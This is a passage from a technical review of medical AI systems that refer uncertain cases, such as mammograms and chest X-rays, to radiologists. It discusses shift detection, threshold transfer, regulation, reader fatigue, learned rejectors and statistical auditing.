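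Their method distinguishes changes in disease prevalence from changes in image appearance by comparing old and new exams. It compares the model's outputs, and it compares the images after a separate network has turned them into short lists of numbers. If either comparison finds a difference, the method estimates how common the disease is among the new exams, resamples the old exams to match that rate, and compares again. If the difference disappears, the method attributes it to prevalence. If the images still differ, their appearance has changed, and comparing the outputs again indicates whether prevalence has changed too.

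With 500 images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 91% of the time on average, across chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. This is promising, but Roschewitz and colleagues created the shifts by resampling existing collections, and some were large. In one, the share of X-rays with pneumonia rose from 4% to 20%. Smaller changes at a real site would be harder to classify, and each mistake could lead to the wrong repair. The lung nodule example also suggests that both kinds of shift often occur together at a new hospital.

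Their tests with 1,000 chest X-rays also bear on monitoring. Comparing images detected every change of scanner and of the balance between men and women, but only 65% of the changes in prevalence. Comparing outputs was better for prevalence but detected only 60% of shifts on average across the three kinds. Using both together detected nearly all of them. A hospital that watches only its scores and referral rate may therefore miss a new scanner. Even a perfect detector would not show whether the uncertainty scores still rank the AI's errors above its correct answers, because checking that requires knowing the right answers.

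### Cut-offs that seem to travel well

Some cut-offs do still work in new settings. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied language-model summaries of medical documents. Their system refers single sentences, rather than whole cases, to a clinician for checking. It flags statements in the summary that the source may not support, and sentences in the source that look important but seem to be missing from the summary. The cut-offs for missing content are meant to leave, on average, at most 15% of a document's real omissions unflagged.

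Bedi and colleagues set these cut-offs on each of five document collections, including doctor–patient conversations and radiology reports, and applied them unchanged to the other four. The share of omissions that went unflagged was at most 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and 15.5% in the other. This looks like strong evidence that thresholds need little retuning.

The cut-offs left only about 2% to 10% of omissions unflagged on the collections they came from. This was well below the limit, and the margin offset most of the effect of moving to new collections. But it also meant more reading for clinicians. For the three collections with the longest documents, the system referred between 62% and 72% of the source sentences to them. A rule that refers most sentences will be fairly safe almost anywhere. Bedi and colleagues call the transferred cut-offs inefficient and recommend setting new ones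 on local documents. Their method needs at least 19 of these.

The cut-off for unsupported statements had less margin, and it missed its target in one transfer. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence that was not flagged. When Bedi and colleagues set the cut-off on the shorter documents in a private collection of discharge summaries and tested it on the longer ones, 17.5% of summaries contained such a sentence. When they set it on the longer documents and tested it on the shorter ones, 8.5% did.

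A shift like this can occur even if the scores don't change. Suppose each unsupported sentence has a 2% chance of going unflagged, independently of the others. A summary with five such sentences has a 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% chance of containing at least one that goes unflagged. With ten, the chance is 18.3%. The cut-off works just as well on each sentence, but it has more chances to fail in a longer document. The same would apply to a hospital that sets a cut-off per image and then starts to take more images per exam.

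Local calibration clearly improves on a vendor's default. At a default cut-off of 0.5, existing detectors of unsupported statements missed the 15% target in five of seven tests. With cut-offs set on local documents, the same detectors left an unflagged error in 9.7% to 15.9% of summaries. But when a detector ranked sentences badly, calibration could reach the target only by flagging nearly every sentence, in which case the AI may no longer save any work. One small language model had to flag every sentence of every summary in both collections on which Bedi and colleagues tested it.

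The system Bedi and colleagues studied shows a source sentence only if it passes two cut-offs, one for importance and one for being absent from the summary. When they calibrated only the importance cut-off and then added the other without calibrating it, the share of unflagged omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. The Dutch screening design also has two thresholds, so a site that moves one should check the pair again.

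The other result comes from changing the language model that wrote summaries of doctor–patient conversations. The system flagged 13.7% of the summary sentences as possibly unsupported when one model wrote them, and 62.0% when GPT-5 did, with new cut-offs set for the same target. Retuning kept the risk within its limit, but the clinicians' workload more than quadrupled. A hospital that budgets for a certain referral rate can't assume that the rate will stay the same after the vendor's next upgrade, even if the retuning succeeds.

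### Permission to change the rule

Changing a cut-off may also be harder legally than technically, because the cut-off can be part of the product that a regulator has approved. In Grampian, the vendor supplied every new cut-off. In the United States, medical device manufacturers can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a plan for such changes together with the device. Once the plan is authorised, they can make the planned changes without a new application each time.

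FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application.

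These are recommendations, and manufacturers are not required to have a plan. In a webinar on the previous version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that a plan should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new application. A change to a device generally needs one if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. New cut-offs lowered Mia's sensitivity from 98.3% to 91.4% and its recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%, so it would be hard to argue that they were minor. Once FDA has authorised a plan, it expects the manufacturer to follow it as written. A manufacturer that makes a planned change by another method will probably need a new application.

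Changes may differ from site to site. In the previous version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA calls these local adaptations and asks the manufacturer to state which local conditions justify one. The manufacturer should also state in the plan how often changes will occur and whether software or a person will make them. The agency suggests fixed limits for automatic changes. Its examples of suitable changes include accepting images from other makes, models or versions of a scanner, the kind of change that caused the trouble in Grampian.

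A plan for a product like Mia might therefore require the manufacturer to select a new cut-off between 0.1 and 0.5 when a scanner's software changes, using exams from that scanner that include at least 100 cancers. The manufacturer would put the cut-off into use only if sensitivity was at least 90% on other exams from the same site. Every part of this hypothetical plan is specific enough to test. The difficult part would be collecting 100 cancers, which at 8 per 1,000 exams would take 12,500 exams, plus those needed to check sensitivity.

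The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will apply its requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The law firm COBALT lists medical devices among these products. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements to this date. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the standards that would help manufacturers show compliance had been published, and it covers quality management.

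Even with the new date, it may be unclear which rules apply to a referral system. The amendment lets the European Commission limit the AI Act where sector-specific law has similar requirements (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). The law on medical devices is also being revised. The Commission proposed the revision on 16 December 2025 (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*), and the European Parliament is due to vote on it in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, has criticised the position of the Parliament's health committee because it would exempt devices from parts of the AI Act and reduce independent testing.

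### Moving a number or retraining a network

The FDA guidance does not discuss referral rules, but it allows retraining as well as smaller changes, so a manufacturer could include either a new cut-off or a retrained rejector in a plan. The two differ in how much the manufacturer has to specify and test. The 2024 text divides the method for a change into four components, and the table applies them to both kinds of rule.

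| Component | Moving a cut-off | Retraining a rejector |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Local exams with known outcomes | The same, usually with local readers' answers |
| Retraining | None | Training data, network design, reasons for any change in design, and what triggers retraining |
| Evaluation | Errors and referral rate at the new cut-off | The same, plus which kinds of exam have moved between AI and reader |
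| Update | Replace one number | Replace a network |

The evaluation differs most, because a new cut-off can change the decision only for exams with scores between the old and new values, while retraining can change it for any exam. FDA also asks manufacturers to keep test data separate from training and tuning data, which is difficult for both rules when outcomes are rare. Grampian struggled to find enough cancers to choose and check two numbers. A network with thousands of weights would need far more, and if every hospital retrained its own, the manufacturer would have to test a separate rejector for each one.

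If a learned rejector's score has shifted but still ranks the exams well, however, it needs only a new cut-off, with the same paperwork as for an uncertainty threshold. Retraining becomes worthwhile when the score no longer ranks the exams well, because a new cut-off can't change their order. With enough local cases, a rejector could learn that the model's confident answers on a new scanner are unreliable and send those exams to the radiologists. A hospital could get part of this benefit with less work by referring every exam from that scanner until the vendor has retrained the model.

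## How learned rules depend on particular readers

Whether developers train a rejector to predict the reader advantage directly or use Mozannar and Sontag's loss, what it learns depends on which training exams the readers got right. The network therefore reflects an estimate of h(x), the reader's chance of being right on exam x, for the people who read those exams. If another radiologist takes over, or the same one gets tired or takes a course, h(x) changes and the best decision for x may change too, but the network stays the same. For this reason, retraining a rejector for a new hospital usually requires answers from that hospital's own readers.

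Tailor, Patra and colleagues conclude in *Learning to Defer to a Population* that a system trained to defer to one reader "will break" when used with another, giving people cases that the machine would handle better and vice versa. Taken strictly, this means that a hospital would need a new system every time one doctor takes over from another.

The earlier programme of 1,000 exams, with time for 100 referrals, shows how large the effect can be. The model is right on 70% of type B exams and 65% of type C exams. The original reader is right on 95% of type B and 60% of type C. Suppose a second reader takes over who is right on 60% of type B and 95% of type C.

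| Rule | Exams referred | Correct with first reader | Correct with second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | None | 911 | 911 |
| Confidence threshold | Type C | 906 | 941 |
| Rejector trained on first reader | Type B | 936 | 901 |

With the second reader, the rejector goes from the best option to the worst, and the programme would do better making no referrals than using it. The threshold does well with this reader only because the model's uncertainty happens to be highest on the cases this reader judges well.

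### How much readers change during a day

Few hospitals will replace one radiologist with another who has exactly opposite strengths, but the same radiologist's performance can also change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read test sets of mammograms. Specificity was 82.7% between eight and ten in the morning, 71.7% between ten and noon, 81.4% in the mid-afternoon and 74.0% after four. The time of day had no significant effect on the share of cancers the radiologists found.

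In the workshop, a third of the cases were cancers and no patient was at risk. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied real screening instead, using the exams of 1,069,566 women in England and the decisions of 360 readers who chose their own breaks. As readers went through 200 exams without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per exam fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers they found did not change detectably. For part of the data, two readers had read the same exams in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so differences between the women can't explain the trend. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers' ability to tell cancers from normal exams stayed the same, but they became less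 willing to recall women.

Other screening studies differ on how recalls change over a batch or a day. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million Norwegian readings in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches?* and found that both correct and false recalls fell later in a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, summarising Norwegian data, put the drop over the first 100 exams at 0.2 correct recalls and 10 false ones per 1,000 women. An American study of three-dimensional mammograms, described by Allegretto in *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*, found instead that the odds of recall rose by 7% with each hour, which the researchers linked to less experienced radiologists.

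A rule that assumes readers get worse during a session could make the wrong correction. In the English programme, it would send readers fewer exams later in the session, when they raise the fewest false alarms. A single accuracy figure for each hour can also mislead, because a reader who becomes less willing to recall women correctly clears more healthy women but perhaps misses more ill ones.

Referral may change how the readers behave. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues draw on a model of visual search in which people stop searching sooner and are slower to report a target when targets are rare. When an AI keeps mostly normal exams, cancers become more common among the exams left for the readers. The Dutch data have about 9 cancers per 1,000 exams, and if the AI keeps 38% of the exams, the readers could see as many as 14 per 1,000. They might then recall women more readily than they did in the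 records used to train the rejector. The same problem affects a threshold that a hospital chose from those records.

### Rules that follow the reader over time

Mou and colleagues tested whether a learned rule can adapt to a reader whose accuracy drifts. They compared three rules. A time-blind rule learns from all past readings without information about when in a session each took place. A per-position rule has a separate "refer" output for each of the 50 positions in a session. A recurrent rule uses a network that carries memory from one image to the next, and its input includes whether the reader's latest known reading was correct. In use, that result exists only for images that the rule referred.

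For the main test, Mou and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A total of 2,571 crowd workers had labelled 10,000 of these images, in sessions of 200 each. Eighteen workers lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions, and the researchers based simulated readers on three of them. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 had a brief collapse and recovered, while annotator 54 declined more gradually. The worker's accuracy curve set the simulated reader's chance of being right at each point in the session, whatever the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the AI and the reader together.

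| Rule | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-blind | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 |
| Per-position | 93.83 | 93.52 | 94.86 |
| Recurrent | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 |
| Recurrent, without the reader's results | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 |

The gains mostly held up when Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' actual answers. The recurrent rule raised accuracy from 87.7% to 91.5% for annotator 454 and from 89.0% to 90.8% for annotator 1004. For annotator 54, the gain of 0.8 points was within the margin of error.

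The last row of the table shows that the recurrent rule lost at most 0.36 points when it had no information about how the reader was performing, so nearly all of its advantage came from having learned when this particular reader gets worse. The recurrent rule was a remedy for rules that fit one reader, but it worked by fitting that reader more closely.

Such a rule is vulnerable when the reader departs from the usual pattern. Mou and colleagues made the simulated reader 15 points less accurate for five images in a row. On those images, the recurrent rule's lead over the time-blind rule shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points for annotator 1004, and from 0.90 to 0.15 for annotator 54. They also extended the sessions to 60 images, ten more than in training. When annotator 54 was 10 points less accurate than expected on those last ten, the recurrent rule did 1.58 points worse than the time-blind rule.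 The per-position rule, which reused its last output, stayed slightly ahead of the time-blind rule.

The second test used chest X-rays with 14 possible findings. Mou and colleagues based the drift in the reader's accuracy on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose first versions differed more from the corrected ones as the day went on. They rescaled this pattern to the accuracy of three real radiologists, which ran from 0.695 to 0.885. Within that range the drift was too small to change the referral decisions over the week, so they amplified it until the reader's accuracy ranged from 0.5 (chance) to 1. With the amplified drift, the average AUC of the AI and reader together rose from 0.792 for the time-blind rule to 0.837 for the per-position rule and 0.836 for the recurrent one. With a pattern from an emergency department, it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806 respectively.

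Mou and colleagues call this a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. For a hospital, the fact that the drift had to be amplified may matter more than the gain that followed. Tracking a reader helps only if their accuracy crosses the model's on some exams. If the model has an 80% chance of being right and the radiologist's chance falls from 95% to 88% over the day, the exam should go to the radiologist at any time of day.

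### The missing threshold

None of these experiments includes a plain confidence threshold, although their design makes one an obvious rival. The simulated reader's chance of being right is a number p(t) that depends on the position t in the session and not on the image. The optimal rule then refers an image when

highest class probability ≤ p(t)

which is a confidence threshold that moves during the session. While the reader is right 98% of the time, it refers every image on which the model is at most 98% sure. Once the reader is down to 70%, it refers only those on which the model is at most 70% sure. If the model's confidence is accurate, no learned rejector can get more answers right than this rule, which consists of 50 numbers.

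The experiments therefore show that ignoring large drift hurts performance, but not that a hospital needs a learned rejector to deal with it. Only the replay of real answers could have revealed such a need, because the reader's accuracy could depend on the image only in that replay, and it had just 200 answers per person.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with a threshold rule. The rule uses a threshold of 0.5 and picks a reader at random, in a setting where the readers' skill is fixed. If it does badly, that may be due as much to the choice of reader as to the choice of which cases to defer.

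Dang and colleagues' own method keeps learning during use, as readers join, leave and change. After each case, it learns only whether the decider it chose was right. A system that has stopped referring cases to a tired reader therefore cannot detect when that reader has recovered, a problem Mou and colleagues also acknowledge. Dang and colleagues avoid this by choosing at random in a small share of cases, with all diagnoses and all available readers equally likely. With two diagnoses, three readers and random choices in 5% of cases, 2% of patients would receive a randomly chosen diagnosis. No clinic would accept this, but one might accept the occasional extra referral that Mou and colleagues suggest.

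Learning during use is also slow. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method's total extra loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed rule of the same kind, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average extra loss per case therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. In breast screening, the results would also arrive years late, whereas the longest delay that Mou and colleagues tested was ten images.

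### Readers the rule has never met

A hospital whose staff changes often could fit its rejector to the average reader. Training would then use the share of readers who were right on each exam instead of a single reader's result. The two readers with opposite strengths average 77.5% on both type B and type C. Their average advantage over the model is larger on type C, where the model is weaker, so the rule refers type C and makes the same decisions as the threshold. If the readers work equally often, this rule gets 923.5 exams right on average. A rule that took account of who was on duty would refer type B when the first reader was working and type C when the second was, and would get 938.5 right on average.

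Tailor and colleagues developed a rule of this second kind that also works for readers absent from its training data. Before a shift, the new radiologist reads a small set of old exams with known diagnoses. A network turns each exam, together with the radiologist's answer and the correct one, into a list of numbers, and averages the lists into a profile. The rejector receives this profile along with each new image. It has trained on many readers and their profiles, so it can adjust to a new reader without retraining. In a refined version, the old exams that most resemble the current image get more weight in the profile, so a reader who is weak overall can still be assigned the kinds of case they read well.

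The rule was tested on everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. Training used ten simulated readers, five of whom were replaced with new ones for the test. Each reader was perfect on one class of image (five for traffic signs). On the rest, the reader gave the right answer with a set probability and otherwise guessed. When that probability was low, the readers were specialists, and the rule clearly beat one fitted to the average reader. The gap narrowed as the probability rose to 0.95 and the readers became nearly identical.

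Tailor and colleagues expect the method to work for unfamiliar radiologists because all radiologists have had similar training. But the more similar radiologists are, the less benefit there is in distinguishing between them.

If a reader has no warm-up exams, the system decides nearly 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe because the system has no information about the person it would refer cases to. In a hospital, this would mean the AI decides almost every case whenever a substitute has skipped the warm-up. The researchers also suggest switching to the average-reader rule in such cases, which seems the better choice.

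The method assumes that new readers come from the same population as the old ones. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* says that population methods can perform worse when this assumption is false, and attributes this to the networks receiving information about each class in a fixed position. If most of the training readers were good at recognising melanoma, for example, the network may learn to refer suspected melanomas regardless of who the reader is, when it should have learned to refer a case if the reader is good at that diagnosis.

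The proposed fix hides class names from the rejector, which instead receives figures such as the model's confidence in its most likely diagnosis and the reader's estimated skill on that diagnosis. These are close to the two quantities the optimal rule compares, so the fix brings the learned rule closer to one a person could write down. The fix improved results with unfamiliar readers on medical images and on a set of photographs with real people's answers, while using fewer annotations than other methods.

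The estimates of skill are Bayesian, as in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), so they start from a prior guess and change with each answer. In a simple version, the guess is 50% and counts as much as two answers. A reader who gets 4 out of 5 melanomas right then has an estimated skill of 5/7, or 71%, while one who gets 80 out of 100 right has 81/102, or 79%. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also deals with readers with few past answers. It trains one model for all of them, because separate models could not share information about similar readers.

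In the conformal method of Bary and colleagues, the model's uncertainty alone determines whether a case goes to the AI or a reader. A change of staff therefore affects only which reader gets a case, although the hospital has to assess any new reader. The drawback is that an ambiguous image goes to a reader even if no reader would do better than the model. Bary and colleagues leave changes in readers' performance over time to future work.

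### Stable referrals and stable results

Defenders of the threshold can say that it never fits a reader in the first place. This is true of which exams it refers, but the results still depend on the readers. If R is the set of referred exams, the expected number of correct decisions is

sum of m(x) over the exams outside R + sum of h(x) over the exams in R

where m(x) is the model's chance of being right. If the readers' accuracy changes from h(x) to h′(x) and R stays the same, the total changes by the sum of h′(x) − h(x) over R. It makes no difference how anyone arrived at R. If readers become 5 points less accurate on every exam, the programme loses 5 correct decisions per 100 referrals, with a threshold or with a learned rejector.

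A fixed rejector, like a threshold, therefore refers the same exams whoever is on duty. The number of errors can still vary with the reader under either rule. Whoever sets a threshold assumes that readers will do well enough on all the exams it refers, and the rule includes no check on whether they do. That assumption was wrong from the start for the first reader in the example.

A carefully chosen threshold also depends on particular readers, but only through one number. Konuk and colleagues' best referral rate holds for the doctors in their data, and Zhang and colleagues set their cut-off at the second decider's overall accuracy. If that accuracy changes, the best cut-off changes too.

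Unlike a threshold, the rejector selects the exams on which its training readers had the largest advantage over the model. Some of that advantage was due to chance or peculiar to those readers, so their replacements will tend to do less well on the same exams. This problem is greatest when the new readers are good at different kinds of exam from the old ones. It is much smaller when all readers get somewhat worse on every exam, as with general tiredness, because both rules then lose equally per referral.

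Rules that track the reader's performance can keep the number of errors steadier by changing which exams they refer, but two women with identical exams may then get different treatment. A radiologist might see one exam at nine in the morning, while only the AI sees the other at five because the radiologist was reading less accurately that afternoon. A threshold that moves with the time of day would have the same effect.

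### Records of individual accuracy

To track a reader, a hospital has to keep a dated record of a named person's right and wrong answers. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only for the referral decision. The warm-up exams of Tailor and colleagues, which in effect test readers at the start of a shift, could be misused in the same way.

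A hospital can use pooled answers without names to train a rejector for the average reader, or to draw the joint error curve for a threshold, but it forgoes any gain from knowing who is on duty. That gain was 15 correct decisions per 1,000 exams in the example with two opposite readers, but it may be close to zero for readers who differ little. A hospital could reasonably ask for evidence that its readers differ in ways that matter before it starts keeping records on each of them.

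Tracking can also weaken human oversight. When a reader's estimated accuracy falls, the AI takes over more cases, and fewer people are in a position to notice its mistakes. Mou and colleagues say readers should remain able to override the system. For that to work, the hospital would have to show them the exams the AI has kept, which would take up some of the time the system was meant to save.

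## What an auditor can verify

An outside auditor of a referral system has to establish what the rule is, how well it performs and whom it affects. A threshold makes the rule very easy to establish, but it helps less with assessing performance and hardly at all with finding out whom the rule affects.

To check a threshold rule, an auditor needs the formula, the threshold and a log of the scores. The auditor can then use a spreadsheet to recompute the uncertainty u from each score s and check the decisions for 10,000 exams, without access to the images or the model.

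To check a learned rejector in the same way, the auditor needs the network's weights, the exact inputs and the software to run them. If the hospital has kept all of these, the auditor can replay every decision, and a match is as conclusive as one in the spreadsheet. But the spreadsheet check can't confirm that s came from the approved model. For that, the auditor has to run the images through the model, so a full check of a threshold rule requires that model's weights too.

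### How many cancers a test needs

Suppose a hospital promises that its AI will miss at most 2% of cancers. A miss is a cancer in an exam that the AI classifies as normal without deferring to a human reader, so readers' mistakes don't count. If the true miss rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no misses among n cancers would be 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 149. An auditor who tests the rule on 149 cancers and finds no misses can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 2%.

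If 0.8% of the women screened have cancer, a test that needs 149 cancers requires about 18,600 exams. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate at two London centres, where screening detected 352 cancers in 45,602 women (0.77%), enough for two tests of 149 cancers each. The researchers in Grampian had only 31 cancers left to check one of their new cut-offs.

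The test is also hard to pass. A rule that misses 1% of cancers, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of missing none out of 149. If the auditor allows one miss, the test needs 236 cancers, or 29,500 exams.

The result depends on which cancers the auditor counts. Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and found another 136 cancers between screening rounds and 235 at the next round. Counting these doubles the number of cases, to 723, but the usual pair of human readers had recalled only 48% of the 723 women. Many of these cancers are hard to see on the first mammogram, so an AI that decides a large share of the exams itself would probably miss far more than 2% of them. A 2% limit is realistic only for cancers that readers found at the time, and a test on those can measure only how many of the readers' finds the AI misses.

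### Testing many rules on the same cases

A hospital will usually want to see the results for several thresholds before choosing one. This is risky because the best-looking option may owe its result to chance. The risk is small when the thresholds are all on a single score. The sets of referred cases are then nested, so neighbouring thresholds treat almost all cases alike, and chance affects their results in much the same way.

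The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality makes this exact. Let F(t) be the true share of cases with a score of at most t, and Fₙ(t) the share in a random sample of n cases. Then

P(Fₙ(t) is off by more than ε at any t) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For an error of 2 percentage points, ε = 0.02, and the right side drops to 0.05 when n reaches ln(40) / (2 × 0.02²), or 4,612. The referral rate at threshold t is 1 − F(t), so a sample of 4,612 exams gives the referral rate at every threshold to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, without requiring any diagnoses.

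Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single average, has the same right side, so by this calculation checking every threshold takes no more cases than checking one. A sharper calculation for one threshold needs about 2,400 cases at most, so the real saving is smaller. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to the error rate on retained cases at a fixed threshold, where n counts only retained cases. If the AI keeps 38% of exams, as in the Dutch simulation, getting 4,612 retained exams requires about 12,100 exams in total.

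The inequality for all thresholds can also cover the AI's errors. The auditor gives every case that the AI got right an artificial score above all the thresholds, so the share of cases at or below a threshold t is the share that the AI would keep and get wrong. With known outcomes for 4,612 cases, the auditor can estimate this share to within 2 percentage points at every threshold, which is too coarse for a system with an error rate of 2%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) relies on the same property of thresholds for language models, but its guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. For finite samples, it recommends splitting the data repeatedly and counting how often the error exceeds the allowed limit.

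Suppose a developer tests 1,000 unrelated rejectors on the same cases and chooses one after seeing all the results. Each rejector has its own chance of a misleading result, and the union bound adds these chances. Keeping the total to 5% requires 1,000 × 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ 0.05, which takes about 13,250 cases. With a small sample, a rejector can look better than it is. If all 1,000 truly miss 3% of cancers, about 11 of them will miss none in a test on 149 cancers, and the developer may well choose one of those.

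For thresholds on one score, 149 cancers are enough even if the hospital picks the highest threshold that produced no misses among them. Raising the threshold can only add misses, so the hospital can pick one with a true miss rate above 2% only if the lowest such threshold also produced no misses. The chance of this is again at most 0.98¹⁴⁹. For 1,000 unrelated rejectors, the same guarantee requires 491 cancers, or about 61,400 exams.

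| Claim, at 95% confidence | One frozen rule | All cut-offs on one frozen score | Best of 1,000 unrelated rejectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate is at most 2% (no misses seen) | 149 cancers | 149 cancers | 491 cancers |
| Referral rate is known to within 2 points | 4,612 exams | 4,612 exams | 13,246 exams |

These numbers don't show that a learned rejector is harder to validate. A developer who trains a rejector on old records, freezes it and tests it once on fresh cases has only one rule to check, so the first column applies. If the frozen rejector produces a score with a movable cut-off, the second column applies too. The last column applies to anyone who uses the test cases to choose among many options, including a hospital that tries 1,000 formulas for the uncertainty score.

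*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to set and certify a cut-off for a system that accepts or rejects answers to mathematical problems. Developers can fix the cut-off on development data and then certify it on separate calibration data, or they can choose it after seeing the calibration errors, which requires a correction for multiple options. In both cases the certificate covers the complete frozen system, so a change to any component invalidates it.

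Learned rejectors take more work to test because each retrained version has a new score and needs a new test. A hospital that moves a threshold while the model and the patient population stay the same can reuse its old test, which already covered every threshold. If a developer retrains a rejector because it failed a test, the same cases no longer provide an independent test of the new version. A single test that covered every network training might produce would need an impractical number of cases. The first layer of Jitkrittum and colleagues' rejector has 64,000 weights. At 16 bits per weight, the union bound over all possible settings of that layer requires almost 900 million cases.

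### Guaranteeing the error on retained cases

A hospital may prefer to start with a maximum error rate and have a procedure find the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed such a procedure for a finished classifier with any confidence score. The user supplies labelled cases that played no part in training, a target such as 2% errors on retained cases, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The procedure then works as follows:

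1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and take the confidence of the middle case as the first threshold.
2. Count the AI's errors on the cases at or above this threshold, and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate.
3. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold so that the AI keeps more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat with the remaining half of the range until the search has narrowed to one threshold.

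The upper limit on the error rate comes from the binomial distribution. If e of the n retained cases are errors, the limit is the error rate b at which the chance of seeing e or fewer errors is exactly δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the search tries. Dividing δ by k applies the union bound again. The search keeps k small by halving the range at each step, so a sample of 5,000 cases takes only 13 tries.

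For example, suppose the AI makes 10 errors on 1,000 retained cases, an observed error rate of 1%. With δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 1.7% if someone fixed the threshold in advance, and about 2.2% if the search found it in 13 tries. In the second case, the threshold would narrowly miss a 2% target, so the search would move to a stricter one.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, their network misclassified about 6.5% of all images. With a target error of 1%, the AI kept 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, it kept only 21% of the images with a target of 2%. The error on fresh images stayed below the calculated limit in every experiment. Researchers still use the method, for instance to identify molecules in *When should we trust the annotation?*.

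The guarantee also holds for a learned reject score, because the proof does not depend on how the ranking was produced. A poor ranking only reduces the number of cases the AI keeps. But the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones, so a scanner update can void it, and it does not cover the readers' errors. In its basic form it is also nearly useless for screening, because cancer is so rare that an AI that calls every exam normal would meet a 1% error target. The hospital would have to limit the errors among women with cancer, and Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of missed cases and false alarms to future work.

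### Comparing cases just either side of the cut-off

Once a system is in use, an auditor can check whether referral improves decisions by comparing the readers' answers on the referred cases with the AI's, if the AI's answers are on record. Palomba and colleagues use this method. In their study of chest X-rays, at a referral rate of about 20%, the doctors were right 21 percentage points more often on the referred images than the AI would have been. Multiplying this by the referral rate gives the gain for the whole system, about 4 points.

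The record is often incomplete. A vendor may refuse to release the AI's answers to cases it referred, and no reader has looked at the cases the AI kept. If the cut-off is sharp, an auditor can still compare the AI with readers on cases close to it. With a threshold of 0.4, an exam with u = 0.399 stays with the AI and one with u = 0.401 goes to a reader, though the two are about equally difficult. If accuracy jumps at the cut-off, the most likely reason is the switch from the AI to a reader. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to study the effect of admission to a school with a minimum test score.

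Suppose the AI is right on 82% of 500 exams just below the cut-off, and the readers are right on 90% of 500 exams just above it. Referral then raises accuracy by an estimated 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 12. Accuracy may already be rising or falling with the score, so Palomba and colleagues fit a line to the accuracy on each side and compare the two lines at the cut-off.

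The size of the jump is an estimate of the reader advantage at the cut-off. The hospital should refer more cases if the jump is positive and referrals cost nothing, and fewer if it is negative. On simulated data, Palomba and colleagues found large negative effects when the AI kept 30% of cases or less and large positive effects when it kept 60% or more. They found no significant effect between those levels, where the combined accuracy of the AI and the reader also peaked.

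On real data, most of the estimated effects were not significant. The test sets were small, and the AI and the people may have been about equally good near the cut-off. A hospital with few exams near its cut-off would have the same problem. The comparison also gives no information about exams far from the cut-off, such as those with u = 0.9.

Estimating an effect from the jump at the cut-off assumes that the accuracy of the AI and the accuracy of the readers both change smoothly there. Palomba and colleagues point out that data can disprove this assumption but can't confirm it. The assumption would fail if, for instance, every exam above 0.4 also led to an ultrasound scan, because the jump would then include the effect of the scan.

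The method works for any fixed score with a cut-off, so it does not favour uncertainty thresholds in particular. Most of the seven systems in the study were learned. The method does not work directly for a system like that of Alves and colleagues, where a case's destination depends on which other cases are waiting.

### A simple threshold on a score nobody can read

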